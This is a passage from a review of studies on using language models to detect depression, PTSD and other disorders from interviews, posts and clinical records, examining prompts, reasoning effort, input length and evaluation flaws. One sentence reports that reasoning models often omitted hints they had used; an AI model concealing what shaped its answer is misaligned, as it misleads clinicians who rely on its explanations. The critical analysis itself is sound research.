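Examples from a different group of people can also mislead the model. Xian and colleagues took the examples for the English interviews from the Chinese dataset, and vice versa. With Chinese examples, DeepSeek-V3 found 86 of the 125 people labelled depressed in the English set, up from 74 without examples, but wrongly flagged 17 of the other 94, up from 12. With English examples, it still found all 26 Chinese patients but wrongly flagged 20 of the 52 healthy people, up from 12. In both languages, the examples made the model label more people depressed. This helped in the English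 set, where the depressed label included even mild cases, but hurt in the Chinese set.

Few-shot prompts are long because each example is a whole interview. Processing the English interviews cost Xian and colleagues $1.68 with few-shot prompts and $0.08 with answer-only prompts, and took 63 minutes instead of 21. They found no significant difference in performance (p = 0.25) and recommend the answer-only prompt as more efficient. Their recommendation is reasonable for a model whose threshold already suits the task.

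The list of possible answers can also shift the threshold. Xian and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3 on 51,074 social media statements. They started with two labels, normal and depression, then added statements and labels for suicidal thoughts, anxiety, bipolar disorder, stress and personality disorder. The AUC for depression stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, but sensitivity fell from 0.98 to 0.44. The model still ranked the depression posts highly but gave many of them another label. Since many people with depression also have anxiety, a prompt that makes the model divide its answer among several labels could cause it to miss depression in people who have both.

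### Written checklists and implied symptoms

Telling a model to think step by step does little by itself. When Kaliosis and colleagues added only this instruction to their prompt for five models, the correlation rose by less than 0.01 for two models and fell by 0.01 to 0.03 for the other three. Only Llama 3.1 405B's average error improved much, falling from 13.80 to 11.35 points. The ordinary prompt already contained a procedure for finding symptoms and assigning scores, so the test measures only the effect of having the model also write out its steps.

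Writing out a checklist may even make detection worse, because people often imply a symptom without naming it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, tested this on 3,132 tweets that the original annotators had labelled with high confidence, half as depressed and half as not. Three psychology professionals and three trained graduate students marked whether the writer was describing their own state and which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms were present. After reading two worked examples, five small open models answered the same ten questions, explained their answers and gave a verdict on depression.

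The models were more likely to miss depression when a tweet contained no keyword such as "depressed", and more likely to find it wrongly when it did. On the 1,082 tweets where no model had answered everything correctly, Llama 3.1 8B missed 33% of the depressed tweets without a keyword and wrongly flagged 56% of the non-depressed tweets with one. Shao and colleagues then trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect explanations, which improved the reasoning in its checklists. It now wrongly flagged 41% of the non-depressed tweets with a keyword, but it missed 52% of the depressed tweets without one, where people only implied their depression.

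This fits Jin and colleagues' explanation for GPT-4's poor results in PsyEval, that the model listed symptoms and overlooked the person's state. But Shao and colleagues used the same detailed prompt throughout and had no answer-only version, so the models may have missed the tweets less because of the checklist than because they have difficulty with indirect language.

Kaliosis and colleagues tested two versions of the checklist. In one, the model scored four groups of PTSD symptoms and the researchers added up the scores. In the other, the model gave only the total. Asking for only the total was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.41 and an error of 11.02 against 13.91 points. The model's four scores also correlated less with each other than the participants' own scores did (0.53 against 0.71 on average). Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that each separate estimate adds noise,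 which accumulates in the sum.

### Explanations that don't support the verdict

Shao and colleagues examined whether a model that reaches the correct verdict also gives correct reasons. Llama's verdict on depression was right for 83.6% of the tweets, but all eleven of its answers were right for only 39.5%. For about 44% of the tweets, it reached the correct verdict with at least one error in its reasons.

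Llama's joint score is low partly because it counts a tweet only when all eleven answers are right. Its accuracies on the individual questions ranged from 81% to 98%, and independent errors at those rates would give a joint score of about 34%, slightly below the actual one. Mistral had the most accurate verdicts (87.2%) but got all eleven answers right for only 25.2% of the tweets, so its accurate verdicts are not a good reason for a clinician to trust its explanations.

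The annotators found low mood in 92% of the depressed tweets, and no other symptom in more than 27%. This may explain how a model can get most verdicts right, by noticing low mood, and still identify the other symptoms badly.

Kaliosis and colleagues had three trained graduate students check 359 claims from Llama 3.1 70B's explanations of 50 transcripts of actual speech. By majority vote, 95.3% of the claims had support in what the participant had said, and 88.6% drew a correct inference from it. These results suggest that the model seldom invents symptoms. The students also judged whether the model had rated the severity too high, too low or about right, assuming that the inference was correct. Their agreement on this was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04, where 1 is perfect), so the researchers dropped the question.

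The order of the steps matters as well. A language model writes from beginning to end, so reasons that come after the answer cannot have influenced it. The chain-of-thought prompt that Chen and colleagues print tells the model to put the classification at the start and the step-by-step reasoning after it, although their description of the method has the reasoning first. If they used the prompt as printed, its F1 of 0.61 says little about whether reasoning before an answer helps. (For the AUC, they collected the reasoning separately and fed it back to the model, which then scored 0.71, far below the 0.84 of the answer-only prompt.)

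Teng's four stages have a related problem. The model describes the emotions in the interview, decides whether the person is depressed, lists causes and then estimates the PHQ-8 score. In the third stage, it lists factors contributing to depression if it decided the person is depressed, and protective factors such as social support if it didn't. The model therefore estimates the score after listing only evidence that supports a decision it has already made.

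Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer may not actually be based on that reasoning. Sarma and colleagues cite an evaluation by a major developer in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints that the researchers had placed in the prompt.

### Ordinary distress

In direct comparisons, chain-of-thought prompts mostly reduced false alarms, although searching an interview for symptoms might be expected to produce more, since almost everyone sleeps badly or loses heart at times. In Merzougui's study, they did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama. In Chen's study, the chain-of-thought prompt correctly ruled out PTSD in 21 of the 32 high-scoring people without it, compared with 18 for the answer-only prompt and 7 for the few-shot prompt. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4.1 Mini, which had to explain its answers briefly, tended to miss people with anxiety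 or PTSD who were coping well.

Overdiagnosis also happens with plain prompts. Lyu and colleagues tested five commercial models with a single prompt on the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews. Based on the reported scores, GPT-5.5 found 12 of the 14 depressed people and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 33. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 and wrongly flagged 7, and DeepSeek-V4 found 8 and wrongly flagged 8. Some of the people wrongly flagged may have been in real distress but scored just below the questionnaire's cutoff.

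### Prompts and comorbidity

None of these prompt experiments on interviews measured how well a model identifies several disorders in the same person. Chen and colleagues came closest by reporting PTSD results separately for participants with and without depression.

| F1 for detecting PTSD | Also depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Few-shot | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.74 | 0.55 |

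All three prompts did much better on people with depression. One reason is that their symptoms were more severe. Among participants with PTSD, those who were also depressed had a median questionnaire score of 59.5, against 49.5 for the others. Another reason is that F1 rises when a disorder is common in a group, as PTSD presumably was among the depressed participants. The models may also have been detecting general distress, as Lin suspected.

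The chain-of-thought prompt had the smallest gap and the best result for people without depression. Going through the PTSD criteria may have helped the model separate PTSD from low mood. However, the division of participants by depression is doubtful. Chen and colleagues count 42 depressed participants, as Junias and colleagues did, so their group without depression probably includes the 14 depressed people from the test portion.

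In the larger PTSD study, GPT-5's severity estimates also helped identify other disorders. They distinguished people with a clinician's diagnosis of PTSD from those without one with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for depression and 0.64 for anxiety. A prompt that defines PTSD thus produces a score that detects PTSD best but is not specific to it.

### Splitting the interview into themes

Dep-LLM is designed to make written reasoning more reliable, and it needs no training. The model first extracts what the participant said about family, work, mental state and medical history, then writes an overall summary. For each of the four topics and the summary, it estimates how well the evidence fits each of three labels (depressed, healthy and neutral) and writes a rationale for each estimate.

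The system then weights each estimate by how confidently the model wrote the rationale. At each token, the model has a probability for every possible next token. If one option dominates, the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) is low, and Lyu and colleagues define confidence as the reciprocal of the entropy. They average it over the rationale, convert the averages into weights, and add up the weighted estimates for each label. The verdict is "depressed" if

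(support for depressed + support for neutral) / (support for healthy + support for neutral) ≥ 1.

With the default settings, the neutral evidence can't affect the verdict. It adds the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction, which never moves the fraction across 1, so the verdict depends only on whether "depressed" has at least as much support as "healthy".

The weight of a theme is the harmonic mean of the five confidences for that label, divided by the product of the other four themes' confidences. Within a label, more confident themes get more weight, as Lyu and colleagues intend, but across labels, higher confidence lowers the weights. If all five rationales for a label have the same confidence *c*, each gets a weight of *c*/*c*⁴ = 1/*c*³. If the model writes its rationales for "depressed" with 10% more confidence than those for "healthy", the formula as printed gives "depressed"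 about 25% less weight.

Dep-LLM nevertheless did well with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. On DAIC-WOZ, Gemma with a single prompt found 11 of the 14 depressed people and wrongly flagged 11 of the 33 others. With Dep-LLM it found 10 and wrongly flagged 3, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. On E-DAIC, its correct answers rose from 35 to 42 out of 56.

Lyu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing either the themes or the step-by-step instructions left Gemma with 33 of the 47 right, the same as with the single prompt. With both in place, it got 34 without confidence weights, 38 with simple weights and 40 with the full formula. Reasoning through the themes therefore barely helped until the system also changed how it combined the results. Given the formula's odd behaviour, its two extra correct answers over simple weights may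 be luck.

Forty out of 47 is also what Gemini 2.0 Flash got in Merzougui's study with an answer-only prompt.

### Models that reason without instructions

Merzougui and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its yes/no results were the same under the answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts, but its average error was higher with the chain-of-thought prompt (3.79 points against 3.17).

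Researchers can instead vary how long the model reasons. Kaliosis and colleagues set o3-mini and GPT-5 to low, medium and high effort.

| Model and effort | Average reasoning tokens | Correlation | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 453 | 0.388 | 9.56 |
| o3-mini, medium | 1,219 | 0.383 | 8.81 |
| o3-mini, high | 2,238 | 0.422 | 8.23 |
| GPT-5, low | 512 | 0.438 | 8.18 |
| GPT-5, medium | 1,110 | 0.441 | 7.89 |
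| GPT-5, high | 1,896 | 0.451 | 7.72 |

More reasoning improved o3-mini's results on both measures. GPT-5, the better model, also improved, but its gains were smaller and not statistically significant, even with 1,437 people.

Sarma and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models of the same generation on the casebook cases with one or more diagnoses. The casebook lists 163 diagnoses in total. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 125 of them and added 108 wrong ones, while the reasoning model o3-pro found 135 and added 48. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, found 124 and added 133, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 127 and added 86. The reasoning models had significantly higher positive predictive value (p = 0.009), but the difference in sensitivity was not significant.

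This is the best evidence that reasoning helps with comorbidity, mainly by reducing incorrect diagnoses. But the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so running one model with reasoning on and off would have been a cleaner test.

Explicit prompts can still help. Sarma's pairwise check, in which the model considers whether one diagnosis explains another better, also raised positive predictive value significantly (p = 0.007), and the analysis found no sign that it worked differently for reasoning models. With o3-pro, positive predictive value rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, while sensitivity fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Teng's four stages helped the reasoning models o3-mini and QwQ-32B at least as much as they helped GPT-4o.

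One explanation is that these prompts contain more than an instruction to reason. Teng's supplies the PHQ-8 severity bands and a list of things to look for, and Sarma's includes a DSM rule. Kaliosis and colleagues tested such content separately with Llama 3.1 70B. Telling the model who the participants were and how the interviews worked raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.47 when it estimated the total directly. Definitions of the symptom groups reduced the error from 11.02 to 10.03 points. However, a prompt that combined three kinds of background produced a correlation of only 0.41, lower than a prompt with none.

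### Small samples and prompts chosen by their results

Dep-LLM raised Gemma's correct answers on DAIC-WOZ from 33 to 40 out of 47. This is among the largest improvements on that dataset, but it is barely distinguishable from chance. If Dep-LLM corrected seven wrong answers and introduced no new errors, a sign test gives p = 0.02. If it corrected nine and introduced two, p = 0.07. Most of the other differences are only two or three answers.

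The severity scores are no more precise. In Merzougui's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points across 56 people, which gives the average error a margin of about 0.6 points either way. Three of the four improvements that Teng and colleagues report are smaller than this, between 0.10 and 0.26 points. A comparison on the same people has a narrower margin, but Teng and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor repeated runs.

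Most of the studies also tried only one wording of each strategy, so where a chain-of-thought prompt did worse than an answer-only prompt, poor wording could be the reason. In Kaliosis and colleagues' tests without solved cases, one model's error in estimating the total score ranged from 7.80 to 12.34 points depending only on the background information in the prompt. Step-by-step instructions made a smaller difference than that in all of their models. Their sample is large enough to measure such differences, but 93% of its members are men, the average age is 58, and the study concerns PTSD.

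Researchers can also make a strategy look better by choosing its best version after seeing the test results. Merzougui and colleagues correctly tuned their prompts on separate validation interviews, but when they tried several numbers of examples, they reported the best result in their table. They also warn that the models may have seen the DAIC-WOZ data in training.

Lyu and colleagues applied Dep-LLM to Gemma 3 12B, the best of 21 models on the same test, and compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other commercial models. Gemma with Dep-LLM scored higher than all five, with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.76 for Claude, the best commercial model. The average open model with Dep-LLM reached 0.68, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.69 with a single prompt. They did not test Dep-LLM on the commercial models.

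## Experiments on how much text the model is given

Dep-LLM divides a long interview into themes, which changes both the wording of the prompt and the amount of text each estimate is based on. Other studies vary the amount of text more directly. This amount can affect the model's answer in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose the woman who gave up choir talks to her doctor for an hour and mentions her lifelong worrying only near the end. If the transcript is longer than the context window, software may cut off the ending, and the model never receives the main evidence of generalised anxiety disorder. A larger window helps only with this problem. Even if the transcript fits, the model may overlook one remark among 9,000 words. If the doctor ends the conversation after ten minutes, the woman never makes the remark.

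### Whether longer windows helped in PsyEval

Jin and colleagues concluded from PsyEval that the context window is important in complex diagnosis, noting that models with windows of 2,000 tokens struggled while GPT-3.5-turbo-16k did well. They also published the lengths of their texts in characters, so readers can estimate which texts were too long for which models.

| Input | Estimated tokens | 2,000-token window | 4,000-token window | 8,000-token window |
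|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, average user (6,421 characters) | 1,600 | just fits | fits | fits |
| Reddit posts, longest (11,305) | 2,800 | too long | fits | fits |
| D4, shortest (3,035) | 3,000–3,900 | too long | barely fits | fits |
| D4, average (3,641) | 3,600–4,700 | too long | near or over the limit | fits |
| D4, longest (5,464) | 5,500–7,100 | too long | too long | fits |

(The estimates assume four English characters per token, and 1 to 1.3 tokens per Chinese character, which is roughly right for OpenAI's models of the time.)

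The fairest test compares GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, because they differ mainly in their context windows (4,000 and 16,000 tokens). The 16k version scored about 6 points higher on the Reddit posts, but its larger window can't explain the difference, because every set of posts fits in 4,000 tokens. On D4, where many dialogues probably couldn't fit in the ordinary version's window, the 16k version graded only two more of the 130 dialogues correctly. If the window were responsible, the larger gap should be on D4. GPT-4, with twice the window of GPT-3.5-turbo, graded 19 fewer dialogues correctly.

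The D4 lengths may not include the two solved cases in the prompt. If they don't, a typical input held three dialogues and about 11,000 characters, and only the 16k model had room for it. GPT-3.5-turbo would then have lost most of the text and still scored within two dialogues of the 16k version. Jin and colleagues don't say how they handled inputs that were too long. With only 130 dialogues, the comparison could also have missed a real benefit of several points.

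The four models with 2,000-token windows may have done poorly for other reasons. All four were English-only, which was a handicap on D4. They averaged 15.6% there, about the same as the 15.8% average of the two English-only models of the same size with 4,000-token windows. The three small models that could handle Chinese scored between 22% and 25%, so language seems to have mattered more than window size.

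The context window might have affected the results on the Reddit posts, which are in English. The four models with the shortest windows averaged 25% on the single conditions, while the four seven-billion-parameter models with 4,000-token windows averaged 49%. But at most about half of the users had posts long enough to be cut, and even the longest set would have kept more than half of its text. To halve the score, the models would have had to fail on nearly every shortened input. That could happen if the software dropped the beginning of the input, which contains the instructions. A simpler explanation is that three of the four short-window models were built on the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, while all the models with 4,000-token windows were built on the second.

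### Reading more of the same conversation

A better experiment shortens the text while keeping the model and prompt fixed. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, using recordings of 1,108 ordinary primary care visits in the Puget Sound region of the United States, made between 2002 and 2006. The PHQ-9 score was 10 or more for 253 patients (23%). Given an answer-only prompt, gpt-oss-120b estimated the probability that the patient was at high risk of depression. The average visit was 2,374 tokens long, which fits easily in the model's context window, so any difference between the full and shortened versions is due to the text's content.

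| What the model read | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| First 128 tokens, both speakers | 0.611 | 0.293 |
| First 128 tokens of the staff's speech | 0.587 | 0.280 |
| First 128 tokens of the patient's speech | 0.675 | 0.356 |
| All of the staff's speech | 0.743 | 0.476 |
| All of the patient's speech | 0.736 | 0.483 |
| Whole visit | 0.774 | 0.510 |

(AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all cutoffs. Guessing would score 0.23 here.)

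More text clearly helped. Using the whole visit instead of the first 128 tokens raised AUC by several times the sampling error, which is about 0.04 either way for each AUC. But the first 128 tokens alone provided about three quarters of the full text's advantage over guessing on AUC, and half of it on AUPRC. Those tokens are about 95 words, which is less than a minute of speech and an eighth of what the average patient said.

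Some of the later evidence may come from the clinicians. By the end of the visit, the staff's words alone were as informative as the patient's. A doctor who already suspects depression or prescribes an antidepressant will talk about it, and the patients filled in the PHQ-9 as part of the visit, so some recordings may include talk about the questionnaire. Ellie's questions in DAIC-WOZ pose a similar problem. A model that picks up the doctor's suspicion can still be useful, but Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues want to find the cases that doctors miss. They could have tested whether the model does this by scoring only the visits in which nobody mentioned depression.

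Asking a new question may be more useful than letting the person keep talking. *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2025) tested two language-processing systems built for the task, rather than prompted models, on more than 1,400 hours of speech from an automated health screening. Both systems needed answers of a certain minimum length, but past a saturation point, which came later for the better system, a new question helped more than a longer answer. But extra turns don't guarantee new evidence. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, a 2026 study of interviews conducted by GPT-5.6 Terra, raising the limit from 16 to 24 exchanges brought no consistent gain across 53 patient profiles.

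Even a complete transcript of a clinical visit may not fully show the patient's state. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (2026) compared transcripts of real visits with questionnaires in which patients reported their own state. Some aspects of that state never came up in the transcripts, and others appeared only indirectly.

Shortening a text can also change which cutoff works best. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 Mini the first 100 words, the first 1,000 words or all of an interview averaging 2,955 words. The model's ratings of all five personality traits shifted significantly with length. Personality is not a disorder, but depression scores could easily shift in the same way, and a cutoff chosen on full interviews would then be wrong for short ones. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues report only AUC and AUPRC for the shortened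 visits, which would not reveal such a shift.

Interview length weakly predicts depression severity. On E-DAIC, *SIGMA* (2026) predicted severity from only the number of times the participant spoke, and reached a concordance correlation of 0.141 on the test set. Audio and video models could use this clue by accident because software had padded shorter recordings with zeros. Models that processed the padding reached about 0.2, while models that skipped it reached almost exactly 0. Cutting every transcript to the same length removes this clue along with the missing words, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost evidence of symptoms.

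### Giving the model excerpts

If irrelevant talk distracts a model, selected passages should work better than the whole interview. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on DAIC-WOZ in *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system, RED, splits a transcript into excerpts and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms, it fetches the excerpt closest in meaning to a question about that symptom. A language model then judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and if not, the system fetches another. The usual maximum was ten excerpts.

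In the simplest version, the questions are the same for everyone. In the "personal" version, a model first summarises the participant's background from the whole transcript and adapts the questions to it. Zhang and colleagues compared both versions against a prompt containing the whole transcript, using 142 interviews, 42 of them with depressed participants. The counts below are calculated from their published rates, averaged over three runs.

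| Model | Input | Depressed people found (of 42) | Others wrongly flagged (of 100) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole transcript | 33 | 22 | 0.755 |
| | Excerpts, standard questions | 31 | 14 | 0.787 |
| | Excerpts, personal questions | 30 | 14 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4 | Whole transcript | 33 | 27 | 0.728 |
| | Excerpts, standard questions | 31 | 17 | 0.775 |
| | Excerpts, personal questions | 29 | 13 | 0.782 |
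| GPT-4o mini | Whole transcript | 31 | 23 | 0.735 |
| | Excerpts, standard questions | 32 | 20 | 0.762 |
| | Excerpts, personal questions | 29 | 19 | 0.740 |

All three models could take in 128,000 tokens, and the transcripts averaged about 1,400, so nothing was cut off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps even when the whole text fits, because it filters out irrelevant material.

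The comparison can't show whether the amount of text made the difference, because the prompts also gave different instructions. With the whole transcript, the model only has to decide whether the participant is depressed. With the excerpts, it has to score all eight PHQ-8 symptoms, add up the scores and answer "depression" only if the total is above 9. That instruction alone could make a model less likely to answer "depression", which is consistent with the results. With the excerpts, all three models raised fewer false alarms, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 also missed a few more depressed people. Chain-of-thought prompts had a similar effect in several of the prompt experiments. Running the PHQ-8 prompt on the whole transcript would have separated the effect of the instructions from that of the shorter text.

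It's also unclear how much text the excerpts left out. The paper gives their length as 500 tokens, but ten excerpts of that length would be more than three times as long as the average transcript. Zhang and colleagues compared the excerpts with passages that human annotators had marked as important, and found that four excerpts contained 35% of those passages and ten contained 69%. With personal questions, the shares were 50% and 80%, so even the best setting left out a fifth of the marked passages. The excerpts must therefore have been much shorter than 500 tokens. The paper doesn't report how the number of excerpts affected the verdicts on depression, so the best amount of text remains unknown.

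RED reaches an average F1 of 0.90 on the 35 development interviews, against 0.79 for GPT-4o with the whole transcript, a difference of about four people. The full system also adds knowledge about social situations from an outside database and lowers the PHQ-8 cutoff from 10 to 8. Lowering the cutoff makes sense because the interviews often don't cover appetite or movement, so the model's totals come out too low. But if the researchers chose the new cutoff using those same 35 interviews, the score is too optimistic.

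LlaMADRS offers better evidence for selecting passages, since the model's error rose when it read the whole transcript for every item. But the interviewers in that study asked about one item after another, which made the matching passages easy to find. Selection would be harder in a free conversation, where a remark about an early morning might be the only sign of insomnia.

### Dividing an interview by topic

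A large study of psychosis risk illustrates how dividing an interview can go wrong. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 373 people, 78% of whom specialists had assessed as at high risk of developing psychosis. The interview covers 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness and hearing voices. The researchers divided each transcript by hand into one section per symptom, and eleven open models rated the severity and frequency of each symptom from its own section. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified 80% of visits correctly, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58%.

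People don't always keep to the topic of the interview section they are in. Someone may mention hearing voices while answering a question about unusual thoughts, and a model given only the section on voices would miss it. Two experts reviewed the 15 ratings furthest from the researchers' ratings. In four, the participant had talked about a symptom other than the one being rated, and the models' ratings were too high as a result. In another two, the experts thought the model's rating was correct for the text it had, which suggests that the researchers had used information from elsewhere. Fifteen cases chosen for their large disagreements can't show how common these errors are. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues suggest having a model search the full transcript for relevant text instead of giving it a single section, which is close to what RED does.

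The transcripts also stopped after 30 minutes, although the interviews could last more than two hours. By then, high-risk participants had covered an average of 7.2 of the 15 sections and healthy participants 13.0, because people with more symptoms have more to describe. Only 46% of participants met the criteria for high risk on the available text alone, so the researchers had to reassess everyone to get a fair reference label. In depression, a fixed length limit could likewise remove the most text from the people with the most to report. Comorbidity would make this worse, since a second disorder is more likely to come up late.

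### Evidence in the middle of a long text

General reading tests are better at isolating overlooked evidence, because researchers can place the same fact in texts of different lengths. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) gave three open models the same evidence, either alone or inside a text of up to 32,000 tokens. The models used the evidence much less as the surrounding text grew. Two of them, from Alibaba's Qwen family, recovered nearly all of the loss when they got the evidence alone, so their main difficulty was finding it. The third, Gemma 3 12B, had trouble using the evidence even when it was given alone.

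*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that only chooses between given answers, on texts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three lost accuracy as the texts got longer and did worst when the sentence supporting the answer was near the middle. An hour-long consultation of about 12,000 tokens falls within this range. The transcripts of DAIC-WOZ and the Puget Sound visits are well below it, so results on those datasets may understate the problem in longer interviews.

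Stronger models have the same weakness at greater lengths. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. Scores mostly fell steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and some models' scores dropped sharply after that. Reasoning models scored higher at every length and lost a smaller share of their score. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median model lost 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and most models made up answers more often as the text grew.

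Studies of medical records find the same decline but can't isolate its cause as well. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that accuracy was lower on longer obstetric and gynaecological histories and that explanations used less of the relevant evidence, but patients with long histories may also be harder cases. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) grouped questions about 245 patients by where the answer appeared in the record. Accuracy was highest (59.5%) when the answer was 20–30% of the way through and lowest (37.6%) when it was 70–80% through. That gap exaggerates the effect because it compares the best of ten positions with the worst. Accuracy was only two points lower for answers in the middle 40% of the record than for the rest (43.2% against 45.2%). Some errors may also have come from missing text, since the average record had about 78,000 tokens and the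 GPT-4 versions in the study could take only 32,000.

None of the depression studies moved a symptom to different points in the same interview. Researchers could easily do this with a transcript like that of the woman who gave up choir, by putting the exchange about her worrying at the beginning, in the middle or at the end and checking whether the model still names the anxiety disorder. They could then add an hour of unrelated conversation to test the effect of length with the evidence unchanged. No length experiment on depression scored several disorders at once either.

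### Window sizes in 2026

PsyEval's length limits no longer apply to current commercial models, which can fit a D4 dialogue and its solved cases many times over. A prompt with three hour-long interviews as examples and a fourth to judge would need about 48,000 tokens.

Hospitals may prefer to run a model on their own computers to keep patients' words private, as Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues did. The computer's memory can then limit the input to less than the model's advertised window. Basu ran a small Qwen model that accepts 128,000 tokens, but inputs of 32,000 or more exceeded the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so the full-record test used only 16,384 tokens. That is enough for an hour of conversation but would hold only about a fifth of the average record in that study.

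## Patient records, comparisons with clinicians, and pooled results

Hospitals hold far more written notes than recorded conversations, so notes are the most practical material for a diagnostic model. They are also an easier test than conversations, because the clinician who wrote them has already done part of the diagnostic work.

### What a clinician has already put into a record

The woman who gave up choir told her doctor that she used to live for Thursdays. A psychiatrist's note of the same conversation might read:

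> For three weeks, the patient has had early waking, fatigue, loss of interest, poor concentration and 4 kg weight loss. She or he took two days off sick last week and denies low mood. The patient has worried about several topics since age 20 and has never had a manic episode.

The psychiatrist has put what the patient said into the terms of the diagnostic criteria, left out the rest, and added the patient's answer to a question about mania that she would never have raised herself. A model only has to match the resulting list to a disorder. The note resembles the chart summaries in *MENTALBENCH*, on which even small models scored around 90%. It also reflects the psychiatrist's opinion, since someone who suspects depression will ask about more of its symptoms and write down more of the answers.

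Notes on similar patients can differ depending on whether a person or an AI scribe (software that listens to the visit and drafts the note) writes them. Psychiatric News, in *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*, describes a comparison of notes from check-ups at which every patient filled in the PHQ-9. The AI scribes' notes were more likely to mention psychiatric symptoms than notes by people, but 14% of the visits with an AI scribe involved a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant or a referral, against 17% of the others. The patients may have differed in ways the study didn't measure. Still, a diagnostic model could look worse on the AI scribes' notes, because they mention more symptoms but come with fewer diagnoses to grade the model against.

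### Nearly 10,000 hospital admissions

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, used 2017–2024 records of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centres across China. Each record contained the complaint, history and mental examination that a psychiatrist had written at admission. The researchers deleted the names of the admission diagnoses and gave the rest to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. An answer-only prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis.

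Pairs of psychiatrists then compared each answer with the patient's main discharge diagnosis, without knowing which model had given the answer. They marked an answer as partly right if it was close but not exact, such as "mood disorder" for a manic episode.

| Main discharge diagnosis | Patients | GPT-4, exactly right | GPT-4, partly right | GPT-3.5, exactly right | GLM-4-Plus, exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
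| Mood disorders | 3,646 | 75% | 15% | 73% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 2,470 | 77% | 19% | 74% | 77% |
| Anxiety, stress-related and similar disorders | 1,991 | 68% | 16% | 69% | 64% |
| Behavioural and emotional disorders that start in childhood | 635 | 45% | 13% | 47% | 44% |
| Organic disorders, such as dementia | 597 | 66% | 25% | 57% | 70% |
| Substance use disorders | 243 | 86% | 9% | 75% | 85% |
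| All patients, including four smaller groups | 9,923 | 72% | 16% | 69% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 graded depression better than GPT-4 in PsyEval. Here GPT-4 did better on mood disorders and overall, but only by two or three points.

The study groups depression with mania and bipolar disorder as mood disorders and gives no separate figure for it. If partly right answers count as correct, GPT-4 recognised 91% of the patients with a mood disorder, and 86% of the patients it put in that group belonged there. These figures imply a specificity of about 91%. In a group where one person in ten had a mood disorder, the positive predictive value would fall from 86% to about 53%. This is a guess, because everyone in the study was ill enough for a psychiatric ward and the figures may not hold in a different population.

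Several features of the study probably raised the scores. Sun, Yu and colleagues started with 12,819 cases and removed 2,896 with incomplete records or unclear diagnoses, the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. They also left drug names in the notes. Lithium points strongly to bipolar disorder and clozapine to schizophrenia, so a model could sometimes infer the diagnosis from the prescription. The researchers read a sample of the cases and found no consistent giveaways of this kind, but they accept that these two drugs may have inflated some results. The notes and the discharge diagnosis also came from the same hospital. If the admitting psychiatrist's first impression was wrong and nobody corrected it, a model that repeated the mistake would have been marked correct.

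GPT-4 was exactly right for 61% of patients aged 17 or under, and the figure rose with each age group to 79% for those aged 60 or over. Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest this is because older patients have more stable symptoms and more complete records. The mix of disorders may matter just as much. If all 635 patients with childhood-onset behavioural disorders were in the youngest group, GPT-4 was right for 69% of the rest of that group, close to the 70% for young adults.

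The researchers also tried a chain-of-thought prompt on 200 randomly chosen cases and saw an improvement of two or three percentage points. That is a difference of four to six patients, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The study gave each patient one correct diagnosis, so its results don't cover comorbidity. It also had no doctors attempt the same task, so it is unclear whether a newly qualified psychiatrist with the same notes would do better or worse than 72%.

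### Naming the exact disorder

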